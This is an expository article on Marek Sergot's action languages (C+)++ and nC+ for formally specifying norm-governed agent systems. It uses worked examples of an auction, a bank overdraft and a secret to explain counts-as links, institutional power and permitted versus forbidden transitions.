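# Marek Sergot's action languages for norms: (C+)++ and nC+

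## What the language C+ does and what Sergot added to it

(C+)++ is a formal language for describing normative systems, which are sets of interacting agents, human or computer, who act under rules they can break. Examples include an auction and a society of programs that negotiate contracts with one another. Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, published the language in 2004 as an extension of C+, which artificial intelligence researchers use to describe how actions change the world. He and his colleague Robert Craven later called the extension nC+.

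The designer of a system of agents has to write down what the agents can do, what their acts achieve and what they are allowed to do, knowing that some of them will disobey. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, wanted this description to be precise enough for a machine to work out, from a record of what has happened so far, which actions are now possible, valid or permitted, and what would follow from them. The designer should also be able to prove general facts, such as that a procedure always terminates or that two procedures have identical effects.

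In one of Sergot's examples, Jeremy, who is ten, offers to sell his father's car to Alex. People would ordinarily say that Jeremy "made an offer", but legally he didn't, because a ten-year-old has no power to offer the car for sale. He only performed the kind of communicative act that would have been a valid offer if he had held that power. If his father tells him not to offer the car to anyone, Jeremy cannot excuse himself by saying that his offers are void anyway, because his father has forbidden the attempt itself.

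Sergot therefore separates three questions: when an attempt to perform an act succeeds, which acts the system permits, whether or not they succeed, and how whoever runs the system should deal with forbidden acts. He calls the rules that answer the first question constitutive and those that answer the second normative-regulative. The third question concerns enforcement. A designer may well decide to disable every forbidden act in the software, but the acts are forbidden whether or not the designer does so.

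Forbidding an act therefore differs from making it impossible. A designer who leaves forbidden acts out of the model cannot use it to work out what happens after one of them. For example, if no debtor in the model ever misses a payment, the designer cannot use it to determine what a defaulting debtor should do next.

### States, labels and laws

C+ developed from C, a language that Giunchiglia and Lifschitz introduced in 1998. C could describe only facts that are either true or false. Giunchiglia and colleagues extended it to variables with any range of values in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* (2001). Giunchiglia, Lee, Lifschitz, McCain and Turner gave the definitive account of C+ in 2004, and Sergot builds on that version.

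A fluent is a variable whose value can change from one state to the next, such as the position of a train. A state gives a value to every fluent. An action constant is a variable that describes what happens between two states. A transition is a triple (s, ε, s′), in which the system starts in state s, event ε occurs, and the system ends in state s′. The states and transitions together form a labelled transition system, which one can draw as points joined by arrows, with each arrow labelled by its event.

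In many transition systems the label is a bare name. In C+ it is an interpretation of the action constants, which means that it gives a value to every one of them at once. Sergot imagines three trains, a, b and c, that can move in a compass direction or stay idle, and can whistle as they do so. One possible label is

{move(a)=W, whistle(a), move(b)=idle, ¬whistle(b), move(c)=S, whistle(c)}

where ¬ means "not". Train a goes west whistling, b stands still in silence, and c goes south and whistles. A formula such as "a whistles and b does not" is true of this label in the same way that a formula about positions is true of a state. When a label satisfies the formula α, Sergot calls the transition one "of type α". Simultaneous actions need no special treatment on this scheme, and "not doing α" has a plain meaning, which it lacks in dynamic logic, an older logic of actions and programs. Nor does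 an action constant have to name an action. It can record a property of the whole step, for example that the step is unusual, or that it is forbidden.

An action description is the set of laws that defines one transition system. C+ has three kinds of law.

| Kind of law | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Static | F if G | In any state where G holds, there is a cause for F |
| Fluent dynamic | F if G after ψ | There is a cause for F in the new state if G holds there and ψ was true of the old state and the label |
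| Action dynamic | α if ψ | There is a cause for the transition to be of type α if ψ is true of the old state and the label |

Most descriptions use shorthands for the second kind. In these, ⊤ is a formula that is always true, ⊥ one that is always false, and ∧ means "and":

```
α causes F if H     =   F if ⊤ after H ∧ α
inertial f          =   f=v if f=v after f=v   (for every value v)
nonexecutable α     =   ⊥ if ⊤ after α
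```

The word "causes" is a poor choice, as Sergot warns. If Jack is tired whenever he leaves work, a correct C+ description may contain the law "leaves_work(Jack) causes tired(Jack)", even though leaving work does not tire him. The long form, with "after", gives the law's meaning.

### A light switch

Take one fluent, *on*, and one action, *toggle*, each either true or false. Three laws describe the switch:

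```
inertial on
toggle causes on if ¬on
toggle causes ¬on if on
```

Two states and two labels give eight triples (s, ε, s′). For each triple, one collects the heads (the parts before "if") of all the laws whose conditions it meets. The triple is a transition only if s′ is the only state description that satisfies all of these heads. Put loosely, every fact about the new state must have a cause, and the causes must not conflict. Labels must pass a similar test, but it excludes nothing here because *toggle* is what Sergot calls an exogenous action, one that needs no cause within the model. Starting with the switch off, the results are as follows.

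| Label | New state | Facts with a cause | Transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| toggle | on | on | Yes |
| toggle | ¬on | on, ¬on | No, the causes conflict |
| ¬toggle | ¬on | ¬on | Yes |
| ¬toggle | on | none | No, *on* has no cause |

The four triples that start with the switch on mirror these. Four transitions remain: toggling reverses the switch, and not toggling leaves it alone.

Persistence has to be declared in C+. Without the law "inertial on", nothing causes the switch to stay as it is, so both arrows labelled ¬toggle disappear and only toggles can happen. Adding that law restores the arrows, but other laws can remove arrows. For example, "nonexecutable toggle if on" deletes the arrow from on to off, which is how C+ represents that switching the light off is impossible. A house rule against switching off the light has to be represented differently, because the arrow should still be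 there under such a rule.

Sergot's version adds a second fluent, *loaded*, and an action, *load*, that makes it true. The description then has four states and sixteen transitions, including some in which someone loads and toggles at the same time. The designer doesn't need to write a law for that combination, because its effects follow from the laws for the two actions.

Static laws give actions indirect effects, and can also have consequences that a designer doesn't expect. In another of Sergot's examples, a person may be alive, rich and happy. Winning the lottery makes the person rich, and losing a wallet makes the person not rich. A static law makes every rich person happy, so winning the lottery also brings happiness, although no law connects the two directly. Another static law, "¬rich if ¬alive", ensures that the dead are not rich. Replacing it with "⊥ if rich ∧ ¬alive" would exclude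 the same states, but dying would no longer cause a person to stop being rich. A rich person could then die only by losing the wallet at the same moment. Laws that allow the same states can thus allow different transitions between them, and a designer who checks only the states will miss the difference.

### From laws to answers

For computing, an action description becomes a causal theory, a set of rules of the form F ⇐ G. Sergot and Craven, in *Logical Properties of Nonmonotonic Causal Theories and the Action Language C+*, read such a rule as "if G, then F has a cause", and stress that this is weaker than "G causes F". They call the formalism nonmonotonic because an extra rule can add models as well as remove them, as the inertia law did for the switch. The translation stamps every variable with a time, so that the first toggle law becomes on[i+1] ⇐ toggle[i] ∧ ¬on[i]. A second step, called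 completion, gathers all the rules with the same head into one formula of ordinary propositional logic. For the head *on* this gives

on[i+1] ↔ (toggle[i] ∧ ¬on[i]) ∨ (on[i+1] ∧ on[i])

where ↔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". The light is on at the next moment exactly when somebody has just toggled it from off, or when it was on before and still is.

Sergot proves that the models of the causal theory for m steps are exactly the paths of length m through the transition system. The theory for the switch has four models when m is 1 and sixteen when m is 3. Completion preserves the models if the head of each law is a single atom (a variable with a value) or ⊥, and no atom is the head of infinitely many laws. Sergot considers this limit unimportant in practice. The Causal Calculator (CCalc), a program from the University of Texas, does the translation and passes the formulas to a standard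 satisfiability solver, which searches for models.

Many kinds of question reduce to such a search. To confirm that a light that starts off and is toggled twice must end up off, one adds the claim that it ends up on and checks that the solver finds no model. To plan, one asks the solver for a path from the present state to a goal, first with no steps, then with one, then two, and so on. Sergot concedes that this kind of planning is simple-minded, because it does not distinguish events that an agent can bring about from events that merely might occur. In the lottery example, winning counts as a valid plan for becoming rich.

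### The additions and their history

Sergot added two things to C+. The first is a set of laws by which one action counts as another in given circumstances. C+ can state that walking to work is a way of going to work, with the action dynamic law "go if walk", but the resulting label {go, walk} is the same whether Jack goes by walking or does two unrelated things at once. The second addition marks states and transitions as green (permitted) or red (forbidden) and keeps the red ones in the model. The 2004 account of C+ presents the language mainly as a notation for causal theories. Sergot instead emphasizes the transition system, because computer scientists already have temporal logics and model checkers, which are programs that automatically verify properties of such systems.

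The report on (C+)++ appeared in June 2004 as an Imperial College technical report, and Sergot revised it in April 2005. The name nC+ was in use by July 2006, when Sergot and Craven (2006) presented *The Deontic Component of Action Language nC+*, which covers the part of the language that deals with permission, at a workshop in Utrecht. In 2008 the two published *Agent strands in the action language nC+*. A strand is the part of a transition that one agent performs, and it allows a designer to mark the transition as unacceptable for one agent but not for another. They also built a faster language related to C+. Craven and Sergot's *The Language EC+* restricts the laws that a designer may write so that each query can be answered from only the information relevant to it.

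In nC+, the rules that colour states and transitions are part of the description that generates the transition system. The latest reformulation, *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, including Craven and Sergot, 2023), instead starts from a transition system without colours, however it was produced. It states the norms separately in a modal logic, which has operators for what holds in all or some states or transitions. The norms then determine the colouring, so a designer can keep one account of everything the agents could do and try out different sets of rules on it.

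C+ has a successor, BC+, which Joseph Babb and Joohyung Lee, a co-creator of C+, first presented at a conference in 2015. The extended version, *Action Language BC+* (Babb and Lee 2025), includes a case that C+ gets wrong. Two switches must always be in opposite positions, so flipping one moves the other. C+ also allows them to swap positions when nobody touches either. Each switch's new position counts as the cause of the other's, so every fact has a cause and the triple passes the test for a transition. BC+ excludes such circular causes and can still express every C+ description that meets the condition on heads.

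## An auction: when one action counts as another

The first of Sergot's two additions turns C+ into a language that he calls (C+)+. It introduces formulas of the form "α counts as β", where α and β describe actions. Sergot begins with a republic in which a newborn child becomes a citizen if either parent is one. Plain C+ can express this rule in one law:

```
birth(child, father, mother) causes citizen(child) if citizen(father) ∨ citizen(mother)
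```

In (C+)+ the designer can write two laws instead:

```
birth(child, father, mother) counts as acquires_citizenship(child) if citizen(father) ∨ citizen(mother)
acquires_citizenship(child) causes citizen(child)
```

Both versions also contain a law under which a birth makes the parents happy. Their happiness doesn't depend on the republic's rules, but the child is a citizen only because the birth counts as an acquisition of citizenship under those rules. The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as a birth, from institutional facts, such as citizenship, which depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C".

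Separating birth from acquiring citizenship lets other acts have the same institutional effect. Naturalisation can also count as acquiring citizenship, without the designer having to restate what citizenship involves. The separation also makes prohibitions more exact. If the republic forbids couples to have a second child, it forbids a birth, but people can still lawfully acquire citizenship by naturalisation. Sergot admits that such a small example hardly shows how much the extra structure helps.

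### What the link means

Each state gives a truth value to every "counts as" formula that the designer has declared, just as it gives a value to every fluent. If "α counts as β" is true in state s, then every transition from s of type α is also of type β. In symbols, where ⊨ means "satisfies":

if s ⊨ (α counts as β) and (s, ε, s′) is a transition, then ε ⊨ α → β

The transition has the effects of both α and β. But α does not count as β merely because every α from s is also a β, since that could be a coincidence or have a physical cause.

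A designer could remove the same arrows with the law "nonexecutable α ∧ ¬β", but Sergot wanted the model to distinguish conventions from impossibilities and to let actions change conventions. In one of his examples, starting a race makes switching on a light count as a signal from then on.

To run such a description, one translates it back into C+ by adding an action dynamic law for each link:

```
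β if α ∧ (α counts as β)
```

This is the earlier law "go if walk" with one more condition. The label of Jack's walk is still {go, walk}, but the state now records whether walking counts as going. If β is a conjunction, each part has its own law. The only other addition is some bookkeeping for links between logically equivalent formulas. Sergot proves that the translated description has the same states and transitions as the original, so CCalc can answer questions about it.

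The added law gives β a cause when α occurs, but it does not prevent β from occurring without α. Suppose that waving a flag counts as starting a race, and that the designer has made *start* exogenous, so that it needs no cause. The system then contains transitions in which the race starts although nobody waves. Sergot calls such a start an unsupported institutional action, and removes it with

```
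nonexecutable start ∧ ¬wave
```

If firing a gun can also start the race, the law must also include "∧ ¬shoot". Sergot leaves this law to the designer, because building it into the language would assume that the designer had listed every way of starting a race. Even with this law, an exogenous start could coincide with a wave at a time when waving does not count as starting the race. Making *start* false by default, instead of exogenous, prevents this, because a start then needs a law to cause it.

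### Three bidders

Jeremy "made an offer" to sell his father's car only in the sense that he tried to. (C+)+ has separate notation for the attempt and the success. "X signals α" means that agent X attempts α, successfully or not, and "X : α" means that X succeeds. An abbreviation connects them:

pow(X, α) = (X signals α) counts as (X : α)

This is institutional power, an agent's capacity to bring about an institutional result through a recognised act. Andrew Jones and Sergot had analysed it in a different logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give an example in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, where banging a table with a wooden mallet closes a meeting only if the person with the mallet has the power to close it.

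Sergot's main example is an auction. Any player can open the bidding, and any player can then raise the current bid by N, up to a fixed maximum. Nobody can bid twice in succession. A player can withdraw for good, unless that player made the last valid bid. "Can" here concerns what makes a bid valid, and permission is a separate matter. With *Max* for the largest allowed amount and X for any player, the powers are:

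```
pow(X, open(N))   if ¬withdrawn(X) ∧ 0 < N ≤ Max ∧ current_bid = none
pow(X, raise(N))  if ¬withdrawn(X) ∧ 0 < N ≤ Max ∧ current_bidder ≠ X
pow(X, withdraw)  if ¬withdrawn(X) ∧ current_bidder ≠ X
```

Only successful acts have effects on the auction:

```
X : open(N)   causes current_bid = N
X : open(N)   causes current_bidder = X
X : raise(N)  causes current_bid = C + N if current_bid = C
X : raise(N)  causes current_bidder = X
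X : withdraw  causes withdrawn(X)
```

The three fluents are inertial, and every power is false unless one of the first three laws makes it true. The law "nonexecutable (X : α) ∧ ¬(X signals α)" rules out a valid bid that nobody signalled. Suppose Amy, Ben and Carla take part and the maximum is 50.

| Attempt | Does the player have the power? | Current bid afterwards | Current bidder afterwards |
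|---|---|---|---|
| Amy signals open(40) | Yes | 40 | Amy |
| Amy signals raise(10) | No, she made the last bid | 40 | Amy |
| Ben signals raise(60) | No, 60 exceeds the maximum | 40 | Amy |
| Ben signals raise(20) | Yes | 60 | Ben |
| Carla signals raise(10) | Yes | 70 | Carla |

When Amy tries to outbid herself, the transition's label contains "Amy signals raise(10)" but not "Amy : raise(10)". No effect law applies, so inertia keeps the bid at 40. Her attempt is still part of the transition, and the auction house could have a rule against it.

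The law for raising does not require that anyone has opened the bidding, so if Ben signals raise(20) at the start, he becomes the current bidder while the current bid remains "none". Adding the condition "current_bid ≠ none" to the law fixes this. A designer could discover the mistake by having the solver search for a path to a state with a bidder but no bid.

### Taking back a bid

The auction rules also let a player revoke a bid until somebody makes the next valid one. If Carla revokes her bid of 70, the auction should return to Ben's 60. But the state after her bid contains only the values 70 and Carla, so the previous bid can't be recovered from it.

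Sergot therefore adds two inertial fluents, *previous_bid* and *previous_bidder*. Each valid raise copies the old values into them, and a revocation copies them back:

```
X : raise(N)  causes previous_bid = T if current_bid = T
X : revoke    causes current_bid = T if previous_bid = T
```

Two similar laws deal with the bidder. A valid bid gives its maker the power to revoke and takes that power from the previous bidder. Revoking uses the power up. Unlike the other powers, this one must be inertial, because it has to last from one state to the next. After Carla revokes, Ben's 60 stands, and he cannot revoke it because he lost the power when Carla outbid him. Even if he could, the system could not restore Amy's bid of 40, because Carla's raise overwrote the record of it.

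A state in a transition system does not record the path that led to it, so any information about the past that a rule depends on must be stored as a fluent. Sergot mentions a rule that permits an agent to attempt three invalid bids but not a fourth. This requires a counter from 0 to 3 for each agent, which for ten agents multiplies the number of states by 4¹⁰, or more than a million. He objects that such fluents also make a description obscure.

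C+ laws connect only neighbouring moments, so a designer also cannot state directly that one action causes another at the next step. Craven and Sergot relaxed this restriction in *Distant Causation in C+* (2005), but Sergot considers their generalisation only a partial solution and had not yet extended it to (C+)++.

### Does the link have exceptions?

Jonathan Gelati, Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and Giovanni Sartor hold that "counts as" is defeasible, which means it holds in general but can fail in exceptional cases. In *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo give the example of an auction, where raising a hand may count as making a bid, but not if the bidder raises a hand and scratches his own head. In their *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency* (2008), a checked invoice counts as ready. But if the order is special and the shipping department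 prepared the invoice, a stronger rule overrides the general one and the invoice is not ready.

Once the link between raising a hand and bidding is true in Sergot's semantics, raising a hand while scratching one's head is also a bid, because it is still a transition of type "raise hand". Sergot describes an odder consequence. If raising a hand counts as starting a race, and no race can start on a wet track, then there are no transitions of type "start" when the track is wet. Every raising of the hand would be a start, so there are no transitions in which the starter raises his hand either, which means that in the model he cannot raise it while the track is wet.

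Sergot replies that the link is false on a wet track. The designer should have written "raise_hand counts as start_race if G", where G describes the circumstances in which a race can start. If the description is a system specification, the strange result is useful because it shows that the designer has left something out of G. The designer needn't list every circumstance at once, since C+ can already express a general rule with exceptions.

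This works for the wet track, which is a fact about the state. It is harder when the problem comes from another action in the same transition. Sergot's auction laws allow different players to act simultaneously. Suppose that Amy's bid of 40 stands, and that Ben and Carla both signal a raise of 10 at once. Both have the power to raise, so both raises are valid. The laws then cause the current bidder to be both Ben and Carla. These effects conflict, so the transition does not exist, and Ben and Carla cannot raise their hands together.

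No choice of G can fix this, because G describes only the state before the bids. Sergot offers an optional law that makes simultaneous signals nonexecutable. It suits software that accepts one message at a time, but it would not be true of a saleroom. The designer can instead write the exception into α. "Ben signals raise(10) and nobody else signals a raise" can count as Ben's raise, and "raises a hand without scratching his head" can count as a bid. (C+)+ allows both, since α can combine several actions and their negations. But the abbreviation pow(X, α) no longer applies, because it covers only X's own signal.

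Sergot's strict link can therefore accommodate his opponents' exceptions, but the designer has to build them into the link, whereas Governatori and Rotolo leave the general rule alone and add a stronger one. An extra action constant, say *irregular*, makes the designer's task less laborious. If raising a hand counts as a bid when the act is not irregular, and *irregular* is false by default, the designer can add later exceptions as separate laws that make *irregular* true.

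Governatori and Rotolo list the 1996 paper among the accounts on which the link is defeasible, while Sergot finds his own strict condition already implicit in it. The paper's logic supports Sergot. In that logic, if A counts as B in an institution, then "if A, then B" is a constraint on the institution. "If A and C, then B" follows from that constraint, so it is also a constraint, even when C is scratching one's head.

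### Chains of links

Another disagreement is over whether everything counts as itself. Governatori and Rotolo accept this, since they treat "counts as" as a kind of classification. They point out that "counts as" then cannot both be transitive and allow exceptions. Raising a hand while scratching one's head would count as raising a hand, which counts as a bid, so by transitivity it would count as a bid even though it was meant to be an exception. They therefore give up transitivity. Jones and Sergot had kept transitivity and rejected the idea that everything counts as itself, because an act such as opening a window may have no significance in an institution, and then there is no reason to say that it counts there as opening a window.

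The counts-as relation in (C+)+ is not transitive, but effects still pass along a chain of such relations. Suppose that Bob represents Charles at the auction, so that "Bob signals raise(N)" counts as "Charles signals raise(N)". If Charles has the power to raise, Bob's signal results in a valid raise by Charles. However, this does not make the formula "Bob signals raise(N) counts as Charles : raise(N)" true.

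Sergot considered adding a transitivity law, which would make a link true whenever two other links join its ends, but causal theories do not handle such a law correctly. In his example, a relation connects 1 to itself and 2 to itself. This relation is already transitive, so the law should add nothing, but the causal theory has four models, and three of them contain a connection between 1 and 2 that causes itself. The same flaw appears in the example of the two opposite switches, and BC+ later removed it. Sergot could have computed the missing links when answering queries, but a formula might then be false in the description and true in the answer. He left transitivity out and does not consider the loss important.

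### Other languages for institutions

Without (C+)++, a designer has to define power by hand. Artikis and colleagues specified the contract-net protocol, a procedure in which a manager invites bids for a task and awards a contract, in both plain C+ and the event calculus. They use one action, rather than separate actions for the attempt and the success, and call it valid if the agent had the power to perform it. The event calculus is a logic of events and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It lacks the explicit transition system of C+, but it is simpler and runs efficiently for an important class of questions. Artikis and colleagues name (C+)++, which Sergot was developing at the same time, as a third candidate language.

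*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) applies the same approach to a group that shares a resource under a chair. The fluent *powRequest* is true when a member has no request pending. The chair ignores requests from members who lack the power to make them, but the rules do not forbid these requests, so members face no sanction for them. The designer of such a specification must write laws that tie each act's effects to the right power, whereas in (C+)+ the definition of pow does this once for all acts.

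*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, separates physical from institutional actions in the logic itself. Sergot's semantics has no such division, and an action is institutional only because it is on the right-hand side of some link.

In 2006, Owen Cliffe, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget presented a language of their own that includes power. They translate the rules of an institution into an answer set program, a kind of logic program whose solutions a solver can list. Their rules specify which events generate which institutional events, but an institutional event occurs only if the institution also empowers it at that moment. Power is a further condition on the link between an event and the institutional event it generates, whereas Sergot treats the power and the link as the same thing. Unsupported institutional actions do not arise in their language,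 because an institutional event appears in a solution only if some rule generates it.

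## A bank account and a secret: marking what is permitted and forbidden

The auction laws determine which bids are valid, but they don't forbid anyone to make an invalid one. Sergot's second addition, which turns (C+)+ into (C+)++, supplies rules of that kind. It consists of two new laws, one for states and one for transitions:

```
not-permitted F if G
not-permitted α if ψ
```

The first law colours red every state in which F and G both hold. The second law colours red every transition of type α for which ψ is true of the old state and the transition's label. States and transitions that no law colours red are green by default. Sergot considered the opposite default, under which the designer lists what is permitted, and found it awkward. "Oblig F" is short for "not-permitted ¬F", and the same abbreviation works for actions.

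An auction house that regards void bids as a nuisance could adopt this law:

```
not-permitted X signals raise(N) if ¬pow(X, raise(N))
```

Amy's attempt to outbid herself would then be red as well as invalid.

### The green-green-green constraint

Sergot imposes one condition on how the colours of states and transitions fit together: a green transition from a green state must end in a green state. He calls this the green-green-green constraint and builds it into the definition of the colours:

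```
red states       =  { s : s ⊨ F ∧ G for some law "not-permitted F if G" }

red transitions  =  { (s, ε, s′) : ε ⊨ α and s ∪ ε ⊨ ψ for some law "not-permitted α if ψ" }
                    ∪ { (s, ε, s′) : s is green and s′ is red }
```

Here s ∪ ε combines the facts of the old state with those of the label. The last line enforces the constraint by colouring a step red whenever it goes from a green state to a red one.

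In *The Deontic Component of Action Language nC+*, Sergot and Craven argue that any well-formed specification should satisfy the constraint. Without it, an agent could start in a permitted state, do only permitted things and still end up in a forbidden state. They credit José Carmo and Andrew Jones with observing that no stronger connection between the two colourings is plausible.

With this constraint, the designer doesn't have to write a law for every act that leads to a forbidden state. In one of Sergot's examples, a rule forbids a man and a woman to be alone together in a room. Two men, a and b, and a woman, c, live in a house with two rooms, and one person changes rooms at each step. The designer colours only the states, and the prohibitions on moving follow from them. If all three are in one room, only c may leave, because if either man left, the other would be alone with c.

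The constraint does not guarantee that there is always something permitted to do. If every transition from a green state leads to a red state, all of those transitions are red. Sergot and Craven leave it to the designer to check for such states.

### The overdraft

Sergot's main example for the constraint is a bank with one customer, whose balance is always a multiple of 10 euro and can be negative. At each step the customer withdraws 10 euro, withdraws 20 euro or deposits 10 euro. The bank has two rules, in which *withdraw* covers both amounts:

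```
not-permitted balance < 0
not-permitted withdraw if balance ≤ 0
```

| Balance | Act | New balance | Colour of the transition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | withdraw 20 | 0 | Green | Default |
| 10 | withdraw 10 | 0 | Green | Default |
| 10 | withdraw 20 | −10 | Red | Constraint |
| 0 | withdraw 10 | −10 | Red | Second law, and constraint |
| −10 | withdraw 10 | −20 | Red | Second law |
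| −20 | deposit 10 | −10 | Green | Default |

Withdrawing 20 euro from a balance of 10 is red because it leads from a green state to a red one. Neither law directly forbids the withdrawal, because the first concerns only states and the second applies only at a balance of zero or below.

This result depends on colouring the states before the transitions. If we instead began by colouring green every transition that no law forbids, the withdrawal of 20 euro from a balance of 10 would be green. It ends at −10, which is red, so the constraint could hold only if the balance of 10 were red too. The balance of 0 would then be red because a green deposit leads from it to 10, and the balance of 20 would be red because a green withdrawal leads from it to 10. (Sergot instead argues that 20 would be red because a green deposit leads to it from 10, but this does not follow, since the constraint doesn't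 restrict transitions that start in a red state.) The same argument applies to 30, 40 and every higher balance, so every balance would be forbidden.

### Judging an act by its result

The last row of the table marks a break with John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic of 1988, which defines a forbidden act by its outcome:

Fα = [α]V

V means that the current state violates some rule. An action α is forbidden, written Fα, if V holds after every way of performing α, written [α]V. On this definition, a customer who is 20 euro overdrawn must not deposit 10 euro, because the account will still be overdrawn afterwards. Sergot thinks such a deposit is surely permitted. He adds that if the bank had two customers and one was overdrawn, the other would be forbidden to use his own account. Kulicki and colleagues observe that someone with an overdue debt would be forbidden to pay taxes or give flowers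 to a neighbour.

The definition also has trouble with forbidden acts that lead to acceptable states. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that if opening a door is permitted after killing the president, then Meyer's logic permits the sequence of killing the president and then opening the door. (C+)++ can colour a transition red whatever state it leads to. If the bank forbids withdrawals of less than 20 euro because they are a nuisance to process, taking 10 euro from a balance of 50 is red, even though a balance of 40 is acceptable.

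Meyer acknowledges both problems in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019) and describes a repair that he, Dignum and Wieringa made in 1994. The repair compares the states before and after an act. An act that leads from a state without a violation to a state with one is a deterioration, and the reverse is an improvement. An act that does neither is indifferent, so the deposit from −20 to −10 is no longer forbidden in the relevant sense. The green-green-green constraint colours red the same steps that this repair classes as deteriorations. But the repair also classes a withdrawal from −10 to −20 as indifferent, whereas Sergot's bank forbids it with a law about the act itself.

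### Telling a second person

Sergot and Craven found in 2006 that the two colours are too crude. Agent a knows a secret that b and c are not permitted to know. The fluents Kb and Kc mean that b and c know it, and anyone who learns it knows it from then on. The designer writes two laws:

```
not-permitted Kb
not-permitted Kc
```

If a tells b, the transition is correctly marked red. But the new state is also red, so the constraint no longer applies to any later transition. If a then tells c, that transition is green by default, even though it breaks the second law. After one violation, every later act by anyone is green unless an action permission law forbids it.

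The designer could add a law against telling c the secret, but would then need another law for every other way c might learn it. Sergot and Craven also considered leaving some transitions uncoloured, but rejected this because one could then never conclude that an agent in a red state has a permitted way to act.

Their repair is to give each state permission law a name and to keep track of which ones a state violates:

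```
p(b) : not-permitted Kb
p(c) : not-permitted Kc
```

The violation set V(s) contains the names of the laws that state s violates. State s is better than state s′, written s ≺ s′, when V(s) is a proper subset of V(s′), which means that s′ violates everything that s violates and something more. A new constraint replaces the old one:

if s ≺ s′ and (s, ε, s′) is a transition, then (s, ε, s′) is red

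Sergot and Craven call this the better-red-worse constraint, and they call a system that satisfies it a graded transition system. Only the states have grades, so transitions are still either red or green, and action permission laws work as before.

| Who knows the secret besides a? | Violation set with two names | Violation set with one name |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | { } | { } |
| b | {p(b)} | {p} |
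| c | {p(c)} | {p} |
| b and c | {p(b), p(c)} | {p} |

If the two laws have separate names, telling c after b enlarges the violation set from {p(b)} to {p(b), p(c)}, so the transition is red. If the designer names both laws p, as in the last column, the set is {p} before and after a tells c, so neither state is better and the transition is green again. Whether a may tell c after telling b therefore depends on whether the designer treats "b and c must not know" as one norm or two.

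The bank example has the same difficulty. Its law against negative balances is a single norm, so an overdraft of 1,000 euros has the same violation set as an overdraft of 10. Only the separate law against withdrawals forbids the customer from going deeper into debt. If the designer wrote a separately named norm for each level ("not-permitted balance < 0", "not-permitted balance < −10" and so on), every further withdrawal would enlarge the violation set and be red even without the law against withdrawals.

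Some states are neither better nor worse than each other. Suppose the house with two rooms has one named norm against c being alone with a and another against c being alone with b. If c leaves a to join b in the other room, one violation ends and another begins. Neither state's set of violations contains the other's, so the constraint does not apply and the move is green. The number of violations makes no difference, so an act that ended one violation and started ninety-nine others would also be green, unless an action permission law forbade it.

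Sergot and Craven chose this deliberately. Requiring every green transition to lead to a better state would be too strong, since no state is better than one without violations, so every act in such a state would be red. They thought several intermediate constraints were plausible but preferred not to build any of them into the language. They also mention that a designer could give norms weights or priorities, which would make more states comparable.

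### What to do after breaking a rule

Contrary-to-duty rules state what someone should do after breaking another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* names Roderick Chisholm, in 1963, as one of the first philosophers to address the puzzles they cause. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* had examined how far logics that rank possible worlds from better to worse can represent such rules. In the 2004 report, Sergot admitted that his division into green and red is essentially the device used in Standard Deontic Logic, a basic modal logic of obligation, and has well-known inadequacies with these rules. He expected (C+)++ to do better when the breach comes before the remedy, but not to handle every standard test case.

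The bank is an easy case, because the breach and the remedy happen at different times. The law "oblig deposit if balance < 0" requires an overdrawn customer to make a deposit next. Forrester's puzzle is harder, because the breach and the remedy are parts of the same act. In the puzzle, one must not kill, but if one does kill, one must do it gently. A designer can forbid killing and also forbid killing that is not gentle, but then gentle and non-gentle killings are both red. Grading the states doesn't help, because the transitions have no grades.

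Sergot and Craven mention a contrary-to-duty version of the secret, but leave it to a separate paper. Neither b nor c may know the secret, but if a tells one of them, a must also tell the other. The obvious attempt is to keep p(b) and p(c) and add

```
oblig a_tells_c if Kb ∧ ¬Kc
```

After a tells b, this law makes keeping silent red. Telling c is also red because it adds a violation, so a has no permitted action.

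The designer can avoid this by choosing different norms. One, p(any), forbids states in which b or c knows the secret, and another, p(one), forbids states in which exactly one of them knows. A state in which only b knows violates both norms, but a state in which both know violates only p(any). Telling c after b already knows is therefore an improvement and so green, while the first disclosure is still red. The graded system can represent this case, but only if the designer works out in advance which states should count as better.

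### Norms in a modal language

In their 2023 reformulation, Kulicki and colleagues write norms for states and for transitions as modal formulas of these forms:

```
□(F → red_s)
□(F → [→](φ → red_t))
```

Here □ means "in every state", [→] means "for every transition from the current state", red_s means that a state is red, and red_t means that a transition is red. The second formula means that wherever F holds, every transition of type φ is red. The formula φ can also include 0:F, which means that F holds at the start of the transition, and 1:F, which means that F holds at the end.

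Because the language can describe both ends, it can also define the green-green-green constraint, which then becomes optional. The designer leaves red_t to mean "red because of a norm" and defines a second kind of red that adds the effect of the constraint:

red† = red_t ∨ (0:green_s ∧ 1:red_s)

Kulicki and colleagues also define an alternative that is close to Meyer's logic, and a rule about recovery. The table applies all three to the bank example, assuming that the customer also has the option of doing nothing.

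| Kind of red | Besides the transitions that a norm makes red, it covers those that | Deposit 10 at −20 | Do nothing at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red† | go from a green state to a red one | Green | Green |
| red* (close to Meyer) | end in a red state | Red | Red |
| red‡ (recovery) | go from a red state to a red one, when a green transition to a green state is available | Green | Red |

Under the recovery rule, a customer who can clear the overdraft with one deposit must do so. At −20 no single deposit is enough, so the rule does not apply and even doing nothing is green. Kulicki and colleagues still regard the original constraint as a fundamental principle and expect designers to use red† most of the time. They consider the recovery rule more open to challenge, especially when there are several agents.

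Neither rule helps when every available act leaves the agent in a red state. In one example, a woman has an overdue debt of £20,000 and £10,000 in cash. She can pay off half the debt or buy a car. She is in debt either way, so both transitions are green. To forbid buying the car, the designer needs a conditional norm: in any state with an overdue debt and cash in hand, every transition in which she does not pay is red.

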